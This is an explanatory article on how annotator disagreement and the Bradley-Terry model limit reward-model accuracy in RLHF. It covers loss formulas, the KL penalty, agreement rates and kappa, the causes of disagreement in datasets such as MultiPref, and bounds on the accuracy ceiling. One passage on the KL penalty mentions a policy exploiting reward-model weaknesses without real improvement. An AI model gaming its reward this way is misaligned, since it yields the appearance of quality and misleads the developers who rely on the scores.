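# Annotator disagreement and the Bradley-Terry model as limits on reward-model accuracy

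## What is a reward model, and how are its accuracy and annotator agreement measured?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements, so that the responses people prefer score higher, and then use the scores to adjust the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because most people can choose between two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one.

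Annotators, the people who judge which of two responses is better, do not always pick the same one. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, whoever is reading. If two annotators choose differently on the same pair, the model's ranking must contradict one of them. This limits how accurate a reward model can be, by an amount that depends on how often annotators disagree and why.

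### One comparison, from screen to score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) sets out the pipeline that most later work follows. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then compared outputs from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, the researchers adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

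A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere and physics. The annotator sees the prompt, both responses and a control for recording a choice, and picks A.

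The scale annotators use to compare two responses varies by project. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 5-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an 8-point scale from Anthropic's early work without a tie option. Developers then usually discard the gradations and record only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so the data is the same whether an annotator found A marginally clearer or found B useless.

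Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking annotators to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

The reward model is typically a language model with a different last layer. Where the original layer produced probabilities for the next word, the new one produces a single number for the whole response. To connect those numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

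P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The score represents a latent utility, an unobserved value of the response that the labels are assumed to reflect. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning on its own.

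Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer (A) a score of 1.8 and the vague answer (B) a score of 0.6. The margin is 1.2, so the formula gives a probability of 0.77 that the annotator chooses A. The annotator did choose A, so the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the annotator had chosen B, the margin would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which for this pair means widening the margin in favour of A.

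### From scores to a tuned policy

The language model that developers optimise against these scores is called the policy, because it is a probability distribution over responses. The simplest way to use a reward model without changing the policy is best-of-n, in which the system samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user gets the second.

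Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, warn that a policy trained on reward alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without any real improvement. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise the average of:

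r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the current policy, and π_start(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The constant β controls how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a response scores 1.8 and is now 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the score after the penalty is 1.5. Averaged over the policy's responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and researchers call the whole term a KL penalty.

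Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the preference pairs in one stage. Liu and colleagues show that this method relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it inherits the same assumptions about annotators.

### Accuracy and agreement

The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which it scores the labelled winner higher. Random guessing would score 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models reached 69.6% accuracy on the unseen group, compared with 72.4% on labelers from the training groups. The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so these accuracies look better than they would on most classification tasks.

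Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of what developers want. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert calls it a proxy for a proxy, since the aim is a good policy. One gap, visible in the formulas above, is that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives the common definition of the agreement rate among people, which is the probability that two different, randomly chosen annotators make the same choice on a randomly chosen question. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the rate is one third. If a fraction p of a large population (the preference share) prefers the first response, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A preference share of 80% gives an agreement rate of 68%.

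Raw agreement flatters the annotators, because two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First annotator chose B | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so the observed agreement Po is 0.70. Each chose A half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then:

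κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the ratio as the raters' agreement beyond chance divided by the agreement beyond chance that perfect raters would have reached. Here, perfect agreement would have been 50 points above chance, and the annotators' agreement was 20 points above it.

The same 70% agreement gives a different kappa when chance agreement changes. With three equally popular options, such as A, B and tie, chance agreement falls to a third and kappa rises to 0.55. If both annotators favour the same side, chance agreement rises and kappa falls. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the second response was chosen 1.78 times as often as the first in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. Two annotators who both leaned that way and agreed on 70% of pairs would have a kappa of about 0.35.

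### How the test set changes the figure

A reward model's measured accuracy depends both on the model and on which labels and pairs the evaluators kept. In a hypothetical test set of four pairs with five votes each, a reward model gives the higher score to the majority's choice in every pair.

| Pair | Votes for A | Votes for B | Soft label (share for A) | Majority label | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
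| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | A | A |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | A | A |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | B | B |

The model is 100% accurate against the majority label, which is the label most annotators chose for each pair. Against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, it is 80% accurate, since it matches 16 of the 20 votes. Without the contested third pair, the second figure would be 87%. Across all the pairs, two randomly chosen annotators agree only 65% of the time. The model agrees with a random annotator more often than that because it always picks the majority's choice.

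Human judges also agree more often with a majority than with another individual. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, whose judges were mostly graduate students, found that two judges agreed 81% of the time when neither declared a tie, while a single judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time. Part of such a gap arises because a judge whose own vote counts towards the majority is more likely to agree with it.

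A majority label also depends on who votes. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label every item. On the 2,885 items where Jha found both groups internally unanimous, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, including opposite winners on 9.2% of items. Jha treats the 9.2% as a lower bound because unanimous items are easier. Across the full dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so their "majority" label often depended on a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the two groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items.

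A soft label avoids the problem by recording the fraction of annotators who preferred each response. Training can use these fractions by weighting the loss for each possible winner by its share of the votes. If seven annotators in ten prefer A, the weighted loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, where the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. But soft labels need several votes per pair and a dataset that keeps them. Of four public datasets that Jha examined, each PRISM conversation has a single participant, and HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores. As of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

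Ties also complicate both measurements. When annotators can declare a tie, one annotator's tie and another's vote for a response count as a disagreement, so leaving ties out raises the agreement rate. In the 2023 study, agreement between two human judges was 63% with ties and 81% without. Reward models produce ties too, when they give two responses the same score. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score videos, notes that published benchmarks usually drop these pairs from the accuracy calculation. One model, VisionReward, ties on 21% of all pairs and scores 71.3% on the rest. Counting ties as wrong would lower its accuracy to roughly 56%, and it ranks second or seventh of nine depending on the rule. As a compromise, *IRPM* (2026) gives each tie half a point, the average score from breaking ties at random.

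Dropping contested pairs probably inflates a model's measured accuracy most, because the model is most likely to get those pairs wrong. *ReFigBench* (2026) compares an automated judge of reconstructed scientific figures with human annotators. Excluding ties, the judge matched 72.4% of human choices. Agreement was close to chance when the judge's two scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart. The same judge would therefore score 87.0% on a benchmark that kept only the pairs with the widest margins. These margins come from the judge's own scores, so they only indirectly indicate where people disagree.

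Benchmark builders filter their data, often for good reasons. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which presents a reward-model benchmark for AI agents, ran a second automated comparison on every pair and kept only the pairs where it confirmed the first verdict. Two human annotators then checked a sample, and a third settled disputes. Their kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 would correspond to raw agreement of about 86% to 93% if the annotators chose each of two options equally often. That agreement is high, but it was measured after the pairs with conflicting automated verdicts had been removed.

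### Slips and tastes

None of these measures distinguishes between two very different reasons for a split vote. One is label noise, which is variation that reflects no stable preference, such as a slip, a lapse of attention or a guess. The 2023 study of judges contains a clear example, although the judge was GPT-4. It compared two responses to a question about how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One response gave the correct answer, 19. The other listed the range from −14 to 4 but miscounted it as 20. GPT-4 repeated the miscount and chose the wrong response, even though it answered 19 when asked the question separately. A human annotator in a hurry could make the same mistake, and would reverse the choice after recounting.

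The other reason annotators disagree is that their tastes differ, even though each annotator's preference is stable. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. One is in neat rhyming couplets, and the other is looser and includes a joke about the fish's three-second memory. A reader who likes couplets and a reader who likes the joke will disagree about which poem is better without either being mistaken.

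When each annotator labels a pair of responses only once, the dataset can't show whether they disagree because of mistakes or because of different preferences. If 70% of the labels favour response A, everyone might prefer A but choose B by mistake 30% of the time, or 30% of annotators might consistently prefer B. If each person labelled the pair several more times, nearly everyone would choose A most of the time in the first case, while 30% would keep choosing B in the second.

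## How often do annotators disagree, and is it error or taste?

When two people judge the same pair of responses and both pick a side, they usually agree 60% to 85% of the time. The rate depends on the task, the annotators and whether the study counts ties. It is harder to establish how much of the disagreement is label noise and how much is taste.

### Early measurements

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers gave crowdworkers four texts at a time and asked them to pick the most positive continuation of a passage of fiction or, in another task, the best summary of a Reddit post. Two crowdworkers made the same choice 38% of the time on the first task and 46% on the second, compared with 25% for random guessing. (The main text presents these figures as agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, but the appendix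 table, which lists every kind of pairing, gives them for pairs of crowdworkers.) Two of the researchers, labelling a sample of the same questions, agreed 62% and 61% of the time. They had designed the tasks, while the crowdworkers were working to a fast turnaround, so at least some of the crowdworkers' disagreement probably came from haste or from misunderstanding the instructions.

The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), put more effort into training labelers. The researchers gave them feedback on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73%.

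They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed with each other. This is some evidence of error, since a real difference of taste should remain after discussion. But the researchers may also have settled on a common rule, or one of them may have given in.

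InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on prompts that ranged from brainstorming to rewriting, which was close to the rate for summaries. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without its screening test, and they agreed 77.3% of the time. The test screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs, which may do little to raise agreement. Anthropic, which vetted its crowdworkers mainly on writing quality, found in 2022 that they agreed with its own researchers only about 63% of the time.

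### Newer data, with ties and filters

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Two students judged each pair and could choose A, B or neither. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and opposite answers on 19%. On the other 22%, one student chose A or B and the other had no preference.

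Annotators contradicted each other even less often in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas. Two annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time but chose opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators each compared 400 pairs of images. When two of them both chose a side, they agreed 83.8% of the time on average.

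The table puts these results on a common scale. The last column shows what kappa would be if annotators used all the available answers equally often.

| Task | Who is compared | Possible answers | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
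| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Trained labelers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT prompts | Screened labelers | 2, from rankings | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT prompts | Unscreened labelers | 2, from rankings | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic dialogues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Anthropic dialogues (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Graduate students | 3 | 59% | 0.39 |
| Research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | Human annotators | 3 | 44% | 0.16 |
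| Images (*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*) | Human annotators | 2, ties left out | 83.8% | 0.68 |

Agreement has not clearly improved over time, and the tasks differ too much to expect it to. Ties also matter in the image study, where Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) is 0.49 when ties count as a third answer.

Some published datasets have much higher agreement because their developers filtered out disagreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgements for each of more than 40,000 pairs, on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They reported a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they calculated it after keeping only the three judgements on each pair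 that agreed most and dropping pairs where even those three were more than two points apart.

Suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The filter keeps the first three, whose average rounds to −2. The final data shows a clear win for the first response and no sign that two of the five annotators preferred the second. Wang and colleagues say that such a wide spread suggests the task is too subjective or annotators missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of disagreement, so the kappa of 0.890 measures the consistency of the finished dataset, not how often the original annotators agreed.

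Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three of the four were model responses that the researchers had curated to vary along dimensions of values, such as religious tradition versus secular reason. In every country, participants' choices spread widely along these dimensions. Some of that spread is probably chance, since each person's position is based on about 14 choices across two dimensions.

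The same study gave the prompts to 21 language models, and their answers mostly expressed secular and individualist values. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four sampled responses expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Annotators who would disagree about religion can't show it if neither response mentions religion. Ordinary preference data, which developers build by sampling from models, may therefore understate how much people's values differ. It may also contain many near-identical pairs on which annotators more or less guess.

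### Reading the disagreements

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to explain disagreement in preference data. It uses individual annotations from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose public versions had merged these annotations. MultiPref has four judgements per pair, from a pool of 227 annotators according to *ResponseRank* (2025), and its expert annotators have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Annotators could prefer either response slightly or significantly, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per pair scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

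They called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. One vote for "A slightly" and one for "B slightly" would not count, but "A significantly" and "B slightly" would. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The weighted kappas are 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset that went through the same kind of filter as HelpSteer3. Preferences were collected differently for the two HelpSteer2 datasets, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

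To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
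| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
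| Errors | How much a mistake in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because the disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 example of underspecification, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" can reasonably be followed in either of two ways. One response describes itself as a reliable database, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input.

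Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that more than 75% are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. The examples make this plausible. If one reader wants a short answer about necklaces and another wants a long one, both are judging sensibly, and an annotation process that treats one of them as mistaken loses information.

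The method can't establish the proportions, though, because the researchers inferred each cause from the text of the responses. If one response is seven times as long as the other, a reader will naturally attribute the disagreement to length, even if one annotator clicked the wrong button. None of the ten categories covers inattention or guessing, since these leave no trace in the responses. (The "errors" category covers the language model's mistakes.) The coding also required judgement. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.62.

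Disagreement is better evidence of a real difference when annotators' characteristics predict their votes, because random errors should not correlate with age or training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES, a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. The paper itself studies experts who judged AI responses about mental health, and it traces their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms. Such experts could keep disagreeing even if each of them judged consistently.

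### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgements can separate error from taste more directly. Let q be the probability that a particular annotator chooses response A when shown a particular pair. If the annotator sees the pair twice and doesn't remember the first answer, the two choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². For two different people the rate is still p² + (1 − p)², where p is now the average of q across all annotators. Averaging the first expression over annotators and subtracting the second gives:

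retest consistency − agreement between people = 2 × Var(q)

Var(q) is the variance of q across annotators, which measures how much they differ in what they tend to choose. If q is the same for every annotator, the variance is zero, and annotators agree with each other exactly as often as they agree with themselves.

Suppose again that 70% of labels on a pair favour A. If the split comes only from mistakes, q is 0.7 for every annotator, and agreement between annotators and retest consistency are both 58%. If it comes only from taste, agreement is still 58%, but retest consistency is 100%, a gap of 42 points.

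Retests of preference judgements are uncommon. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes one. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). People who had a favourite in each pair and chose it 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at the same rate.

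Participants were more likely to repeat a strong preference than a weak one. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. The overall rate is also imprecise. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a range of about 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. The five-point scale included "about the same", so some of the 24 failures to repeat a choice may be moves to a tie rather than reversals. The study shows that people can be quite inconsistent about which answer they prefer. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement between people this explains, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no second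 person judged the same pairs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had students judge the same material in two formats at different times, once by choosing between two responses and once by rating each response from 1 to 5. The ratings imply a preference, so each student's ratings can be compared with their own choices. A student's two answers matched exactly on 60% of pairs, hardly more than the 59% for two different students choosing between responses. The student's two answers favored opposite responses on 12% of pairs. Two different students favored opposite responses on 19% of pairs when choosing and on 14% when rating.

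If stable differences of taste caused most of this disagreement, the same two students should have disagreed on the same pairs in both formats, but mostly they did not. Levels of disagreement on each pair had a correlation of only 0.2 between formats, and the most contested pairs in each format overlapped by about a quarter. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the Anthropic data is inconsistency. However, changing the format may itself change people's answers, which would make the students look less consistent than they are. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student could have judged accuracy on one occasion and tone on the other.

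How reliable annotators are depends on what they are asked about a pair of responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were, and found that their ratings were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, even with the order reversed. Similarity is arguably easier to judge than preference, because annotators don't have to decide what matters in an answer.

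### When there is no preference to record

A forced choice can produce disagreement between people who would be happy with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, rather than choose a winner. Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

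Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and people who accepted responses at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%, close to the observed 79%. The study is therefore better evidence that people find most responses acceptable than that they agree on which ones are. Even so, if two people find both responses acceptable and have to choose one, their labels may differ without either a mistake or a difference of taste in the usual sense. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a limit on what we can learn from binary labels, because the same votes could come from lasting differences between people, ties hidden by the forced choice, or both.

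Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some labels reflect no preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the respondent answers without having an opinion. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

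Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The researchers found 44 cases where someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures (such as not reading the response) and one as a real but unsettled preference. These counts cover only cases already selected for inconsistency, so they do not imply that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. To classify the cases, the researchers also had to judge whether the content gave someone a reason to have a preference, and that judgment is open to the same doubts as the coding of MultiPref.

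Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how inconsistently each person rated related prompts, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore raised the ratings, which changed some prompts' labels from harmless to harmful. The 18.6% figure is not an error rate for preference data, because the annotators rated prompts and did not choose between two responses.

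The result shows that the majority label can depend heavily on whose ratings are counted, but not that the original labels were wrong. Removing any group of lenient raters, careless or not, would have raised the ratings. Part of the link between consistency and strictness might come from the scale itself, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the charge of carelessness by noting that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters would produce a better reward model.

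A consistency test can also miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would easily pass a retest, so their disagreement would look like a difference of taste, although clearer instructions might remove it. Detecting this would require other methods, such as asking annotators how they understood the question or testing statistically whether it works differently across groups.

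## How does disagreement cap the accuracy a reward model can reach?

A standard reward model ranks a pair the same way for everyone, so the share of labels it contradicts depends on the preference share p. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A. A model that scores A higher matches a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, and a model that scores B higher matches 30% of the time. Mixing the two choices doesn't help. A model that picked A at random 70% of the time would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The best guess is always the more popular response, and it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The accuracy ceiling, C, is the average of this over all the pairs in the test set:

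C = average of max(p, 1 − p)

More training data can't raise this ceiling, because even a model that knew the exact preference share for every pair would miss the minority's labels. It also makes no difference whether those labels come from slips or from differences of taste, as long as the model doesn't know who is judging. (If it does know, and tastes are stable, the ceiling is higher.)

### What the agreement rate implies

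Developers rarely know the preference share for each pair, but they often know how often annotators agree. A reward model's accuracy can exceed this agreement rate, though many researchers treat it as the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the ceiling claim in papers, university lectures and textbook slides. If a share p of annotators prefers one response, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% on a 70/30 pair. A model that always predicts the majority preference matches a random annotator on 70% of labels for that pair. An annotator matches fewer because they are sometimes in the minority.

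The agreement rate does limit where the ceiling can be. Let d be the distance between p and one half, so that d is 0 for an evenly split pair and 0.5 for a unanimous one. Then for any pair:

max(p, 1 − p) = 1/2 + d

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2d²

Averaging over pairs gives C = 1/2 + average(d) for the ceiling and A = 1/2 + 2 × average(d²) for the agreement rate.

For the lower bound, d is never more than 1/2, so 2d² is never more than d. The agreement rate therefore can't exceed the ceiling. For the upper bound, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so average(d) is at most the square root of average(d²), which equals (A − 1/2)/2. Together:

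A ≤ C ≤ 1/2 + √((A − 1/2)/2)

Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed 63% of the time, which puts the ceiling on reward-model accuracy between 63% and 75.5%. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. The Anthropic range is rougher because the formula assumes that both annotators come from the same population.

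Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a version of these bounds in 1967 for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new item the label of the most similar labelled item. With unlimited data, the most similar item is almost identical to the new one, so its label is like a second annotator's vote on the same item. The rule therefore makes errors as often as two annotators disagree. Cover and Hart showed that its error rate R satisfies R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the lowest error rate any method can achieve. Substituting 1 − A for R and 1 − C for R* gives the two bounds above.

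Their result also gives the rule of thumb that at least half of the disagreement rate is unavoidable error, because the nearest-neighbour error is at most twice the lowest possible error. If annotators disagree on 27.4% of pairs, as InstructGPT's did, every model that ignores the annotator's identity will get at least 13.7% of individual labels wrong.

Richie and colleagues used a simulation to show that the accuracy ceiling can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one number attached to each item. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 of their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, who reached 0.16 with each other. With both labels equally common, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 68% and 58%. An agreement rate of 58% allows a ceiling of up to 70%, so the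 classifier was close to the ceiling.

The classifier often kept its advantage when the researchers gave the two annotators different thresholds for choosing a label, but could lose it if the annotators used information that the classifier lacked. A reward model that scores below human agreement may therefore be a poor model, and one that scores above it may still have room to improve.

### The same agreement, two different ceilings

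The range between the bounds is wide because the same agreement rate can result from different distributions of disagreement across pairs. Suppose every pair in a dataset splits 80/20. The agreement rate is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and the ceiling is 80%. In another dataset, annotators are unanimous on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the other 64%. The agreement rate is again 68% (0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the ceiling is only 68%, because no model can beat chance on the evenly split pairs.

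A reward model with 68% accuracy would reach the ceiling on the second dataset but fall 12 points short of it on the first. The two datasets are the extreme cases in the proof. The ceiling is highest when every pair is equally contested, as in the first, and lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, as in the second.

The difference grows when the test set uses majority labels. On an 80/20 pair, a majority of three random voters prefers the more popular response with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. On an evenly split pair, the majority is equally likely to go either way, however many people vote.

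| | Every pair splits 80/20 | 36% of pairs unanimous, the rest evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 68% |
| Ceiling with one annotator's label | 80% | 68% |
| Ceiling with the majority of three | 89.6% | 68% |
| Ceiling with the majority of five | 94.2% | 68% |

Adding voters makes a majority-vote label more predictable without changing what anyone prefers. If 80% of people prefer the same response in a pair and five annotators vote on each pair, a model that always chooses the more popular response could be 94.2% accurate, even though one person in five prefers the other.

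Majority labels can also make improvements easier to detect. On pairs that split 60/40, a model that goes from guessing to always choosing the more popular response gains 10 points of accuracy when scored against single labels and 18 points when scored against the majority of five labels.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots in production, compared reward models trained on pairs from user traffic with untrained baselines. On a test set with one randomly chosen review per pair, training made almost no difference. On a second test set, limited to pairs whose reviewers agreed, the trained models performed strongly, even when their training data contained single, conflicting reviews. The researchers concluded that they needed several reviews per pair to measure improvement. The second test set had more reliable labels, but it also left out contested pairs, which probably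 explains some of the contrast.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

The obvious way to estimate a ceiling is to collect several votes on each pair and average the winning side's share. If five annotators split 4–1 on one pair and 3–2 on another, the estimate is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) developed this approach for classification in general, estimating the Bayes error (the lowest possible error rate) from the average losing share.

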